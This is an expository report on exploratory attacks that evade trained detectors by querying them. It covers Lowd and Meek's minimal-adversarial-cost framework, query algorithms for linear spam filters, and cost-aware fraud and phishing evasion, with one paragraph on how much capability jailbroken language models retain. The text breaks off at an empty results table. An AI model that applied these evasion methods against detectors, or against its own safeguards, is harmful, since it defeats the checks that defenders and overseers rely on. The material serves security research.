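# Exploratory attacks on trained classifiers: finding inputs that evade detection by querying, without learning the decision function

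## What an exploratory attack is

In machine learning security, an exploratory attack targets a trained classifier without interfering with its training. A classifier is a function that assigns each input a class. The classifiers here are detectors, such as spam filters, virus scanners, and systems that detect fraud or network intrusions, which either flag an input or pass it. The attacker studies the detector or sends it inputs to find a version of a forbidden input that passes.

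Spam is the usual example. Suppose a large mail provider's filter blocks a spammer's message that sells well. The spammer opens an ordinary account with that provider and repeatedly sends it altered versions of the message, with a word removed, a synonym substituted, or a paragraph of small talk added at the end. Some versions reach the inbox. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, simulated this set-up with a test account behind the target filter. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, motivate their theory with a similar example, a dummy account on a public email system. As long as the provider does not retrain on the test messages, they do not change the filter and only give the spammer information about it.

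A filter of this kind works on features, which are numbers that a program computes from the message. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) mentions features that record whether each word occurs, compare each word's frequency with its frequency in ordinary language, or count short character sequences. Each message becomes a point in the feature space, which has one dimension per feature. Different messages can land on the same point. For example, a filter that records only which words occur must give the same answer for "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", a pair invented by Barreno and colleagues.

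Feature spaces also differ a good deal between detectors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) compares the spam filter SpamBayes with a detector of unusual network traffic. SpamBayes has a yes-or-no feature for every word or symbol that might appear in an email, so an attacker can change a huge number of features, each with a small effect. The traffic detector had just 54 features, each the volume of traffic on one link of a backbone network, and an attacker could vary each one over a wide range.

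The detector divides its feature space into a flagged region and a passed region, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Each message that the spammer mails to the test account is a membership query: the attacker submits an input of their own choosing and sees which class it receives. The name comes from learning theory, where the question is whether a point is a member of some set. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out how much freedom such queries give to whoever asks them, since the points may be ones that ordinary data would never contain. (A membership inference attack, in spite of its name, is something else. There the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data.)

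### The Berkeley taxonomy

The term "exploratory" is part of a classification of attacks by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed the classification, and the 2010 paper expanded on it. Every attack has a position on each of its three axes.

The influence axis separates causative attacks, in which the attacker controls some of the training data, from exploratory attacks, in which the attacker controls none. The security violation axis describes the harm to the defender. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the detector, while an availability attack causes so many errors, usually by getting legitimate inputs flagged, that the detector becomes useless. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the detector's answers to infer confidential facts about the data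 behind it. The specificity axis, which the Berkeley group treat as a spectrum, runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, where any success is enough.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the scheme with attacks on a spam filter, each of which has a targeted and an indiscriminate form:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless mail full of the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter passes the spam | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
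| Exploratory | Reword or disguise a spam so that the filter passes it | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

The forged-sender attack barely involves the filter, and the paper acknowledges that exploratory availability attacks on a system's learning component are uncommon. It suggests that an attacker who wants to shut down a service, and has no influence over the training, probably has better ways to do it.

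They also describe the exploratory case as a game. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm H, and the attacker then chooses a procedure A for producing inputs. Training data X come from a distribution that the attacker has not influenced, and training yields a classifier f = H(X). The attacker's procedure then produces a new distribution of inputs, A(X, f), and each error that f makes on inputs from it counts as a loss for the defender. In the causative game, the attacker also has a procedure that influences X. The notation A(X, f) leaves open how much of X and f the attacker can see. The attacker might see everything, or might only be able to submit inputs to f and observe the classes it returns. Barreno and colleagues call attacks of the latter kind probing attacks.

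Evasion by querying is therefore an exploratory integrity attack that works by probing. It is also towards the targeted end of the third axis, because the attacker starts with one flagged input, the target instance, written x^A. For a spammer, this is the message they would send if there were no filter. The attacker wants an input that passes and is still close to x^A, as measured by a cost function that reflects how much each change hurts the attacker. A spammer who has twenty campaigns and would be content to get any one through has an easier problem, nearer the indiscriminate end. According to Huang and colleagues, researchers had studied exploratory integrity attacks more than any other kind by 2011, and the known attacks by real spammers on deployed filters tended to be of this kind too.

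### Offline analysis, and a second use of the word

An attacker can also explore a detector without querying it. The 2006 definition includes "offline analysis" as well as probing, and the best-known examples are mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. A detector called stide examined the sequence of a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) through a window of fixed length. Barreno and colleagues recount that in 2002 Tan and colleagues rewrote exploits of two standard programs, passwd and traceroute, to achieve the same ends through different calls. In the rewritten exploits, the shortest run of calls that never appears in normal use was longer than the window, so every run the detector could examine at one time also occurs in normal use. Wagner and Soto, working independently on a similar detector, used finite automata to test whether an attacker could disguise a given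 exploit this way.

These mimicry attacks are fully exploratory under the taxonomy, since nobody tampered with training. But the attackers got their knowledge by analyzing the detector's design. Nelson and colleagues distinguish their work from mimicry because their attacker improves an input by querying the classifier.

Some attacks use queries to evade a classifier but also build a copy of it, so they fall between pure evasion and learning the decision function. Barreno and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, describe one that John Graham-Cumming presented against spam filters in 2004. The attacker trains a second spam filter on feedback from the first, then searches the second for words that will get a spam message past the original.

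Several later papers reserve the word "exploratory" for making the copy. The Berkeley definition from 2006 allows this use, since it describes exploratory attacks as ones that "attempt to discover information about the state of the learner". The 2010 wording, that they "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training", suggests evasion instead. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) follow the 2006 wording in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*. Their "exploratory (inference) attack" aims to build a classifier that gives the same labels as the target, an online service that sorts text into subjective and objective. They collected the service's labels for 10,000 tweets, trained a neural network on half of them, and tested it on the rest. For each label, the network disagreed with the service on just under 13 percent of the texts. They treat evasion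 as a separate, later attack that the attacker plans using the copy.

Other authors use the broader meaning. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) calls every attack on a model at test time exploratory, including evasion and reverse engineering. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a chapter in a book that grew out of the Berkeley work, uses the same taxonomy, and the book has separate parts on causative and exploratory attacks. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) uses both meanings. It treats "evasive or exploratory attacks" as a single class, the opposite of poisoning, then says that evasive attacks "can also have an exploratory nature" when the aim is to gather information about the model.

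This report uses the Berkeley definition of an exploratory attack, which is any attack that leaves training untouched and works by probing or studying the trained classifier. It uses the more common term, model extraction, for building a copy of the classifier through queries.

### The idealised attacker

To prove anything about how many queries an evasion takes, one has to say exactly what the attacker knows and may do. Lowd and Meek set out the basic model, and Nelson and colleagues restated it with more of the assumptions in the open:

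- The classifier is fixed. It does not retrain during the attack, so an early answer still holds later on, and it no longer matters which learning method or training data produced it.
- It is deterministic. The same point always receives the same answer, and there is no reason to ask twice.
- The attacker knows the features, and so knows where in feature space an input lies.
- The attacker may query any point in that space, whether or not a real message corresponds to it.
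- The attacker starts with one flagged example and one passed example.
- The attacker knows what family the classifier belongs to (that it is linear, say) but not which member of the family it is.

Without a passed example, an attacker might query for a very long time in a region where the detector flags everything. With one passed and one flagged example, the attacker knows that any continuous path between them crosses the decision boundary. Both are easy to get. Lowd and Meek remark that for most domains the requirement "is not an onerous assumption", and any ordinary email that arrives can serve as the passed example. Nelson and colleagues use the target instance x^A itself as the flagged example. This simplifies the search, though they note that it makes the attacker less covert, because the queries reveal the attacker's target. They deliberately ignore covertness because they want to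 analyse the best possible attack, not design a practical one.

Knowing the classifier's family can also greatly reduce the number of probes an attacker needs. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that an attacker who doesn't know what type of boundary the learner uses might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole space, whereas one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the adversary knows the learning algorithm. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. They are more willing to allow that the training data, and sometimes the features, may stay secret.

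The assumption that the attacker can freely choose queries is less realistic, and Lowd and Meek call it an idealization. If even this attacker needs many queries to reach some goal, a weaker attacker needs at least as many to reach it. But an attack that is efficient in the model may not work in practice, because a real attacker may be unable to send the queries the algorithm requires.

### An attacker with perfect knowledge

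The theory began with an even stronger attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and assumes that each knows all the other's parameters, including the probabilities the filter has learned from its training data.

Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence feature by feature. Each feature value contributes the logarithm of a ratio: how probable that value is in spam, divided by how probable it is in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter flags the message. Write gap(x) for the amount by which a flagged message x exceeds the threshold. Changing feature i costs the adversary some amount Wᵢ and lowers the total by some amount Gᵢ. The adversary's problem is then to choose the set of changes that

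minimises Σ Wᵢ subject to Σ Gᵢ ≥ gap(x).

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of x. The problem is related to the knapsack problem and is NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solves it quickly to any desired precision if the evidence is rounded to whole numbers. The adversary sends the camouflaged message if the camouflage costs less than the gain from getting through, and otherwise leaves x unchanged. The adversary makes no queries because it already knows everything it needs.

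In a test on a corpus with 481 spam messages, an unprepared naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them in their original form and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message. Dalvi and colleagues then built a second classifier that estimates how likely a message is to be camouflaged spam, and it missed 93. Barreno and colleagues later noted that this defence depends on the defender being one step ahead and the attacker playing optimally against the original filter. If the attacker changes nothing, the new classifier misclassifies some messages that the old one classified correctly.

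Dalvi and colleagues did not think complete information was likely in practice, and they left incomplete information for future work. When their game ran for several rounds, the adversary trained its own naive Bayes model on the classifier's outputs instead of reading the classifier's parameters directly. A year later, Lowd and Meek argued that perfect knowledge of the classifier is rarely available and that real adversaries have to learn about it from "some combination of prior knowledge, observation, and experimentation". Like the 2004 adversary, their attacker looks for the lowest-cost input that passes the filter, but it cannot see the filter's weights and has to work from the answers to queries.

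## The cost of evasion

The idealised attacker already has one input that passes the filter, perhaps an ordinary email from a colleague, and can send it again. It will reach the inbox, but it won't advertise anything. In an extreme case that Lowd and Meek consider, every input is equally useful to the attacker, who then needs no queries because the known example is already as good as any other. Evasion becomes a problem only when changing the attack makes it less useful.

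What it costs depends on the attacker's business. A spammer who deletes the product's name probably loses more sales than one who deletes some other word. A credit card thief can lower the risk of detection by giving up certain purchases, but then gets less out of the card. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Classifier Evasion*, describe an intruder who pads an exploit with instructions that do nothing or falls back on a different exploit. (They count the queries as a second, separate cost.)

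### Cost as a weighted distance

An adversarial cost function A gives each input x a number, zero or more, for what the attacker loses by using x instead of the target instance x^A. Lowd and Meek mostly work with a weighted sum of the changes:

A(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ^A|

The weighted ℓ1 cost of an altered input is Σᵢ cᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ^A|, where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the altered input, xᵢ^A is its value in the target, and cᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. If the features only record which words occur, and every weight is one, the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or removes. A large weight suits a feature that the attack can hardly do without. Nelson and colleagues give the example of the web address that a spam message advertises.

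They also consider the wider family of weighted ℓp costs, (Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ^A|^p)^(1/p), for any p above zero. With p = 2 and equal weights, the cost is proportional to straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change increasingly dominates the total.

The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost among all inputs that pass. Suppose, for example, that a filter computes the score 4x₁ + x₂ and flags any input that scores above 13. The attacker's target is (5, 5), which scores 25, so the attacker has to lower the score by at least 12. Changing x₁ costs 2 per unit, and changing x₂ costs 1 per unit.

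Lowering feature 1 by 3 removes 12 points at a cost of 6. Lowering feature 2 by 12 removes the same number of points at a cost of 12, and lowering feature 1 by 2 and feature 2 by 4 does so at a cost of 8. Each unit of cost removes two points through feature 1 but only one through feature 2, so the attacker should change only feature 1. The MAC is therefore 6, and the attacker reaches it at (2, 5), which scores exactly 13 and passes. Lowd and Meek use the same reasoning for any linear filter with continuous features. The lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of filter weight to cost.

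That rule depends on p = 1. Under the ℓ2 cost with the same weights, the lowest-cost input that passes is (7/3, 11/3), with a cost of 4, compared with about 4.24 for (2, 5). Squaring makes small changes add very little to the cost, so spreading the alteration over both features lowers the total.

Lowd and Meek define the MAC as a minimum, and Nelson and colleagues define it as an infimum, the greatest lower bound. The difference matters when no input attains the bound. If the filter in the example flagged scores of 13 and above, (2, 5) would no longer pass, but some inputs costing 6.1, 6.01 or 6.001 would. The MAC would still be 6, but no input that passes would cost exactly 6.

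### How close is close enough

An attacker who cannot hit the MAC exactly, or cannot afford to, can aim to come near it. Nelson and colleagues define nearness in two ways. A passed input x is optimal to within a factor of 1 + ε if

A(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · MAC,

and it is optimal to within an amount η if

A(x) ≤ MAC + η.

An ε-approximate instance of minimal adversarial cost (ε-IMAC) is an input that meets the multiplicative condition. In the example, any passed input that costs up to 6.6 qualifies with either ε = 0.1 or η = 0.6.

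Suppose the costs are in dollars and the attacker switches to cents. The MAC becomes 600. A tolerance of 10 percent allows costs up to 660, which covers exactly the same inputs as before. An additive tolerance of 0.6 allows costs up to 600.6, which excludes nearly all of those inputs. Changing the units of all the features has the same effect, because distances scale with them, so only the multiplicative condition is independent of units.

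Nelson and colleagues prove that if, for a given family of classifiers and cost function, no efficient algorithm can guarantee getting within some small percentage of the MAC, then none can guarantee getting within a fixed additive tolerance either, however large. The MAC can be arbitrarily large in the chosen unit, so a fixed amount can be an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

The multiplicative form has its own weakness, which is that adding a constant to every attack's cost changes which attacks count as near-optimal. If every attack, altered or not, cost an extra 100, the MAC in the example would be 106 and a 10 percent tolerance would allow costs up to 116.6. Lowering feature 2 by 12 would then count as near-optimal, at 112, even though that alteration costs twice as much as necessary. An additive tolerance is unaffected by the constant. Nelson and colleagues consider independence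 of scale more important in most cases, and a distance from x^A includes no such constant.

The attacker can tell when an input is near-optimal without knowing the MAC. Suppose one input passes the filter at cost C⁻, and the attacker has established that the filter flags every input costing C⁺ or less. The MAC then lies between C⁺ and C⁻, so the passing input is near-optimal if C⁻/C⁺ is at most 1 + ε. In searching for an evasive input, the attacker tries to narrow this gap.

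### Where the definition breaks down

An attacker cannot change some features. A fraudster, for instance, may have no way to alter a credit bureau's records. Such features have infinite weight in the theory, so the attacker can leave them out of the search. If feature 1 in the example were fixed, the MAC would rise from 6 to 12, and the attacker would have to lower feature 2 to −7. If feature 2 were a word count, which cannot be negative, the attacker would have no way to evade detection.

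Features that the attacker does not care about are harder to handle. Their weight is zero, so the attacker can change them by any amount for free. If some combination of free changes lets the target evade detection, the MAC is zero and only a free evasion is near-optimal. But that combination could lie arbitrarily far away in any direction, and no search can cover all of that space. Lowd and Meek avoid the problem by requiring every weight to be positive. Nelson and colleagues suggest giving the free features a small weight, searching, then shrinking the weight and searching again. This may find a free evasion, but if it doesn't, the attacker cannot conclude that none exists, and the guarantee of near-optimality is lost.

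The multiplicative condition also fails when the target lies on the decision boundary. For example, if the target is (2, 5) in the version of the filter that flags scores of 13 and above, any reduction of feature 1, however small, gets it through. The MAC is therefore zero, and since every passed input costs more than zero, none is within any factor of the MAC. The additive condition still makes sense. This case would help a real spammer, and Nelson and colleagues call it a minor hindrance in practice.

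### Two definitions of an easy target

Lowd and Meek used cost functions to define which classifiers are easy to evade, and called the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if a single algorithm can find a passed input of minimal cost for every classifier and cost function in those sets, using polynomially many membership queries. The number of queries can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, the length of the classifier's description, and the length of the attacker's two starting examples. If the algorithm only finds a passed input whose cost is within a constant factor k of the MAC, the set is ACRE k-learnable.

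Not every set qualifies. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier with yes-or-no features that passes exactly two inputs, one low-cost and one high-cost. An attacker who starts with the high-cost input can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many combinations. The cost function matters as well as the classifier. But if the attacker can learn the classifier's exact parameters efficiently, any well-behaved cost function will do, because finding the lowest-cost passed input takes no further queries.

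Nelson and colleagues replaced this definition with another. A family of classifiers is ε-IMAC searchable under a family of cost functions if an algorithm can always find an ε-IMAC with a number of queries polynomial in D, the number of features, and in L_ε. The quantity L_ε is the number of halving steps it takes to narrow the initial gap between the bounds on the MAC to a factor of 1 + ε:

L_ε = ⌈log₂( log₂(C₀⁻/C₀⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

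If the initial upper bound is 16 times the lower one and the attacker wants to get within 10 percent, L_ε is 5.

Nelson and colleagues dropped the length of the classifier's description from the query count because they wanted to cover families of classifiers for which no such length is well defined, and they saw no clear reason why it should determine how hard evasion is. They also made the query count depend on the desired accuracy, k, which Lowd and Meek treated as a constant. The attacker starts with two points instead of three, because the target also serves as the flagged example. They renamed the problem because their algorithms don't reverse engineer the classifier, but look for one good input and leave most of the decision boundary unknown.

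Both definitions have to cover whole families of classifiers because, as *Classifier Evasion* points out, if a family has only one member, the attacker can work out the answer offline and needs no queries. Taken literally, the newer definition ("for all f ∈ F and A ∈ A, there is an algorithm") would let the algorithm depend on the classifier, which would make every family trivially searchable. The theorems prove the stronger property that a single algorithm works for every classifier in the family.

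### Does distance measure the loss?

The definition of the MAC works with any cost function, but the theorems mostly rely on weighted distances, which may not describe what attackers lose. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that they often do not for tabular data, which mix numbers and categories. In their example, a fraud detector sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price but no meaningful distance. Raising the amount from $200 to $2,000 is a large change by any distance, but the thief is better off if the transaction gets through.

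Kireev and colleagues observe that early work on evasion used costs, but that researchers largely replaced them with distances after adversarial examples were discovered in computer vision. The aim there was to make changes that people would not notice, which a fraudster has less reason to care about. Kireev and colleagues return to costs, and allow a feature to cost more to raise than to lower. They also define the utility of an attack as the attacker's gain minus the cost, and assume the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin. The protection offered by a given minimal adversarial cost (MAC) therefore depends on the attacker's gain. A MAC of $20 would deter a thief who stands to gain $15 from a transaction, but not one who stands to gain $2,000.

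Their experiments measured the cost of evasion in dollars. In IEEE-CIS, a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type, at prices they estimated, and could see the detector's scores as well as its decisions. Successful attacks made an average profit of roughly $10 to $125, depending on the model. The evasions their greedy search found had a median cost equal to the true minimum and an average cost 1.8 times the minimum, though a few cost more than a hundred times the minimum.

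Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on an attacker's costs, since a system that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands anyone who pays more. Ignoring the attacker's gains is riskier. When they trained a model on home-loan applications to resist any attack below a fixed cost, some settings increased the attacker's profit, because the training treated every application as equally important, regardless of its value to the attacker.

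Researchers still use distance to measure cost despite this criticism. *CaFA* (2025) presents a "cost-aware" attack on tabular classifiers, but measures cost by the number of features changed and by the largest change after standardising each feature's range. Standardising removes differences in units, but equal standardised changes are still assigned the same cost, whichever feature they affect.

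An input can also be a short distance from the original and still be one that nobody could submit. In tests on network traffic, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that an unconstrained search had set the category code for a connection's state to values as high as 247,739, which corresponds to no state. A version of the search that followed the data's rules avoided this and took little extra time.

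In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rules matter. They attacked a neural network trained on consumer loans, with full access to the model and a fixed limit on distance. When they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid evasions remained. When they enforced a loan repayment formula at every step and froze the fields that a borrower cannot alter, they found 2,832.3. The distance limit was the same both times, so it was almost useless by itself as a measure of how exposed the model was. On the IEEE-CIS transactions, enforcing the rules again produced more valid evasions, but freezing fields suppressed them. The choice of which fields to freeze, by giving them infinite weight, can therefore matter more than the size of the permitted change.

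The effort of evasion can also be measured in time. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) scores changes to phishing websites by how long they take. A change that the operator can make within a day, such as cleaning up the page's links, counts as one unit, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up traffic, counts as four. Most phishing campaigns are over within three days, so operators usually don't have time for the slower changes. Allagan and colleagues then computed the exact minimum number of units needed to evade detection for 300 phishing sites that four types of classifier had all detected. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 92.7 to 96.5 percent, but the median was 2 units for each, and at least 82 percent of the changes were to three features that are quick to change.

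Allagan and colleagues conclude that the price of features limits robustness more than the choice of model does. Their theorem shows that if a given share of detected sites can escape through one change at the lowest price, then at least that share has a minimal cost no higher than that price. This gives the conclusion only limited support, because the size of the share depends on the classifier, and a different one could reduce it. The stronger evidence is that four quite different models had the same median cost in their measurements. When they made it impossible to give a site fully legitimate infrastructure, and used a classifier that relied mainly on infrastructure features, 17 to 19 percent of sites could not evade the ensemble models within the budget, but the median for the other sites did not change.

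A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its safeguards should block, but the answer may be worse than the one the model would have given without safeguards. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss as the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears when a jailbreak succeeds. It reports losses of up to 92 percent on mathematics problems, though some jailbreaks caused almost none. The losses have since shrunk as models improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1 percent for the weakest Claude model tested and 7.7 percent for the strongest.

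An attacker can compute the weighted distance between an input and x^A before sending any queries, and the algorithms for near-optimal evasion rely on this to choose their queries. When the cost depends on the quality of an answer, the attacker learns it only after the input has passed.

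## Evading a linear filter

Lowd and Meek proved their main results for linear filters. A linear filter multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get a score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold T. Naive Bayes filters, maximum entropy filters, and support vector machines with linear kernels all work this way, so the results applied to many of the spam filters in use in 2005.

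The kind of feature determines what a query can reveal about its weight. An attacker can change a continuous feature, such as network traffic volume, by as little as they like, but a word is either in the message or not.

### Continuous features

The attacker starts with the flagged example and changes its features, one at a time, to their values in the passed example. The last change makes the two examples identical, so at some step the classifier's answer must switch from flagged to passed. The inputs just before and after that step differ in only one feature. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness for the feature because it reveals the sign of the feature's weight, which is positive if the flagged input has the higher value. With D features, finding a sign witness takes at most D queries.

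The filter from the previous section flags inputs when 4x₁ + x₂ is above 13. In this example, the attacker's target is (5, 5) and the passed example is (1, 2). Changing the first feature of the target from 5 to 1 gives (1, 5), which scores 9 and passes. The pair (5, 5) and (1, 5) is therefore a sign witness for feature 1, and the feature's weight is positive.

A binary search between these two inputs then gets close to the decision boundary. The attacker tries x₁ = 3, which the filter flags, then 2, which passes, then 2.5, which the filter flags, and so on, closing in on (2, 5).

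Multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number changes none of the filter's answers, so the attacker can set the weight of feature 1 to 1 and now measure the other weights relative to it. Lowering feature 1 by 1, from (2, 5) to (1, 5), puts the input one unit below the threshold. The attacker then runs a line search on feature 2, changing that feature alone in larger and larger steps until the answer switches, and then narrows down the switching point by binary search. A feature with weight w has to change by 1/|w| to make up one unit. Feature 2 has to rise by 4, from 5 to 9, so its weight is a quarter of the weight of feature 1.

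If a feature had zero weight, this search would never end, so Lowd and Meek use the costs to decide when to stop. In the example, changing feature 2 costs half as much per unit as changing feature 1, so feature 2 is worth using only if it has at least half the weight of feature 1. If it did, a change of 2 would be enough to switch the answer. But (1, 7) and (1, 3) both pass, so the attacker can treat the weight as zero and move on without measuring it.

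Finally, the attacker picks the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/cᵢ, returns to the target, and runs a line search on that feature alone. This leads to (2, 5), at a cost of 6.

One feature is enough for the reason given in the previous section: spreading a budget over several features never lowers the score by more than spending it all on the feature with the highest ratio. If the target's score exceeds the threshold by gap(x^A), the minimal adversarial cost is therefore

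MAC = gap(x^A) / maxᵢ (|wᵢ|/cᵢ),

which is 12/2 = 6 in the example. The argument assumes that the chosen feature can move as far as necessary.

The measured weights are slightly inaccurate, so the attacker may pick a feature that is not quite the best, and the last line search adds another small error. Lowd and Meek keep each error within a factor of 1 + ε/4, which keeps the combined error below a factor of 1 + ε for any ε under 8. They prove that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, so an attacker can get as close to the MAC as they like with a polynomial number of queries. Extra precision takes few additional queries, because the number per feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the weights.

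An attacker who follows this method reconstructs the decision boundary, apart from any weights too small to matter, because a point on the boundary and the relative weights fully describe a linear filter. Nelson and colleagues later showed that an attacker can evade the filter without this reconstruction, using fewer queries.

Reconstruction is the goal, though, for an attacker who wants a copy of the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the method to copy logistic regression models that returned only a class, and needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. They note that it fails when the service itself converts raw inputs into features, because the attacker can then no longer change one feature at a time.

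A more recent result also suggests that continuous linear boundaries can be learned with few queries. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and that the learner has a few random examples of the rarer class. The learner then needs a number of membership queries nearly proportional to the number of features. Without such examples, it may need roughly 1/p queries to find the first member of a class with a small probability p.

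### Features that are only on or off

With yes-or-no features, the attacker can only add or remove a word and see whether the filter's answer changes, so they cannot approach the boundary gradually or measure a weight by how far a feature has to move. For most messages, the answer won't change. A word might affect it only in combination with a particular set of other words.

Lowd and Meek prove that finding such a combination can be very hard. They start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given total t. The problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. To turn it into a question about filters, they build a linear filter with one feature for each integer, weighted by that integer, and set the threshold to t. Then they add one more feature, whose weight is a fraction between 0 and 1.

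A sign witness for the extra feature is a message that passes without it and gets flagged with it. The weights of the message's other features must add up to t or less, but adding the extra feature's fractional weight must push the total above t. Because the other weights are all integers, they must add up to exactly t. The extra feature therefore has a sign witness if and only if the subset-sum problem has a solution.

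Suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 9. With a threshold of 12, the extra feature has a sign witness, because 3 + 9 = 12. With a threshold of 11 it has none, because no combination adds to 11, so the feature never affects an answer. Anyone can check a proposed sign witness with two queries, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The problem stays hard even for someone who can read all the weights.

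Learning the filter from queries alone can also take exponentially many queries. Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014), in *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries*, cite a proof by Abboud and colleagues that learning a linear classifier over D yes-or-no features exactly can take 2^(D−o(D)) queries, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The term o(D) becomes negligible next to D as D grows, so in the worst case a learner can do little better than query all 2^D inputs. The difficulty comes from the negative weights. When the weights are whole numbers from 0 to t, Abasi and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only D^O(t) queries, which is polynomial in D for any fixed t.

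### Two changes for one

Even so, Lowd and Meek found an efficient way to evade these filters when every change costs the same. The attacker starts with the passed example and lists every word in which it differs from the target. At first this list is long, because the passed example is some unrelated legitimate email. The attacker then shortens it in two ways:

- Undo a single change, and keep the new message if it still passes.
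- Undo two changes and make one new change in their place, and keep the new message if it still passes.

Each success lowers the cost by one, so there can be at most D successes. The attacker tries at most about D³ combinations between successes, so the total stays polynomial in D. The attacker stops when no combination on the list works, and the cost is then at most twice the MAC.

To see why, suppose the attacker stops at a message y although some cheapest passed message x has fewer than half as many changes. Set aside the changes that x and y have in common, and let R be the amount by which the score still has to fall after those. If x has m other changes, then y has more than 2m. (If m were zero, undoing the surplus changes in y would already have led to x.)

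The m changes in x lower the score by at least R in total, so the best of them lowers it by at least R/m. In y, undoing any single change gets the message flagged, so the remaining changes, of which there are at least 2m, lower the score by less than R in total. If 2m of them are grouped into m pairs, the weakest pair lowers the score by less than R/m. Swapping that pair for the best change in x would lower the score further and use one fewer change. The attacker tries every such swap, so they would have found this one instead of stopping at y.

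The attacker can still stop short of the optimum. Suppose the target's score is 6 above the threshold, and the current message contains three added words that each lower the score by 2. Two other words would lower it by 3 each. Removing one of the three words leaves a reduction of 4, and replacing two of them with one of the stronger words leaves a reduction of 5. The filter flags the message in both cases, so the attacker stops at three changes, even though adding only the two stronger words would be enough.

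This attacker never learns the filter's weights, or even which words matter, and needs to know only that no single removal or swap still evades the filter. The hardness results above do not rule out this attack, because they concern learning facts about the filter that the attacker doesn't need. But the proof is based on the number of changes, so it covers only attackers for whom every change is equally undesirable. It gives no guarantee for a spammer who would much rather add ten ordinary words than remove the product's name.

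The attack also depends on the filter being linear. The filter from the previous section that passes only two messages can be written as a short Boolean formula, a combination of features joined by "and", "or" and "not". But each flagged query rules out only one candidate for the message the attacker would prefer of the two, and with 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ candidates.

Other formulas are easy to evade. If a filter flags a message only when several conditions all hold, such as containing "watch" and not containing "meeting", the attacker can take a flagged message and flip each of its D features in turn, using one query per flip. The flips that let the message through identify the conditions exactly. If the filter flags any message that contains one of several groups of up to k words, testing all possible groups takes on the order of D^k queries.

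### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the swapping method on two spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had volunteered to label, with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. They set the thresholds so that each filter flagged 10 percent of the legitimate mail in the test set, a high rate that they attributed partly to inconsistent labelling.

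The attacker could not change most of the features. It used one of three lists of English words: 23,000 words from a dictionary, the 1,000 most common in the training data, or 1,000 chosen at random. The cost function counted each word added or disguised as one unit. The attacker could change the body of the two starting messages only while searching for the first sign witness.

With 23,000 words and a few hundred changes, the attacker would have around a billion possible swaps to try, so Lowd and Meek took two shortcuts. The attacker never retried a change that had already failed. It also grouped the existing changes into pairs and tried to replace only those pairs, since at least one pair must be average or worse. The factor of two still holds with these shortcuts. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list, and compared the resulting cost with the MAC, which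 they computed from the filter's weights.

| Word list | Filter | Median cost (words) | Median cost ÷ MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
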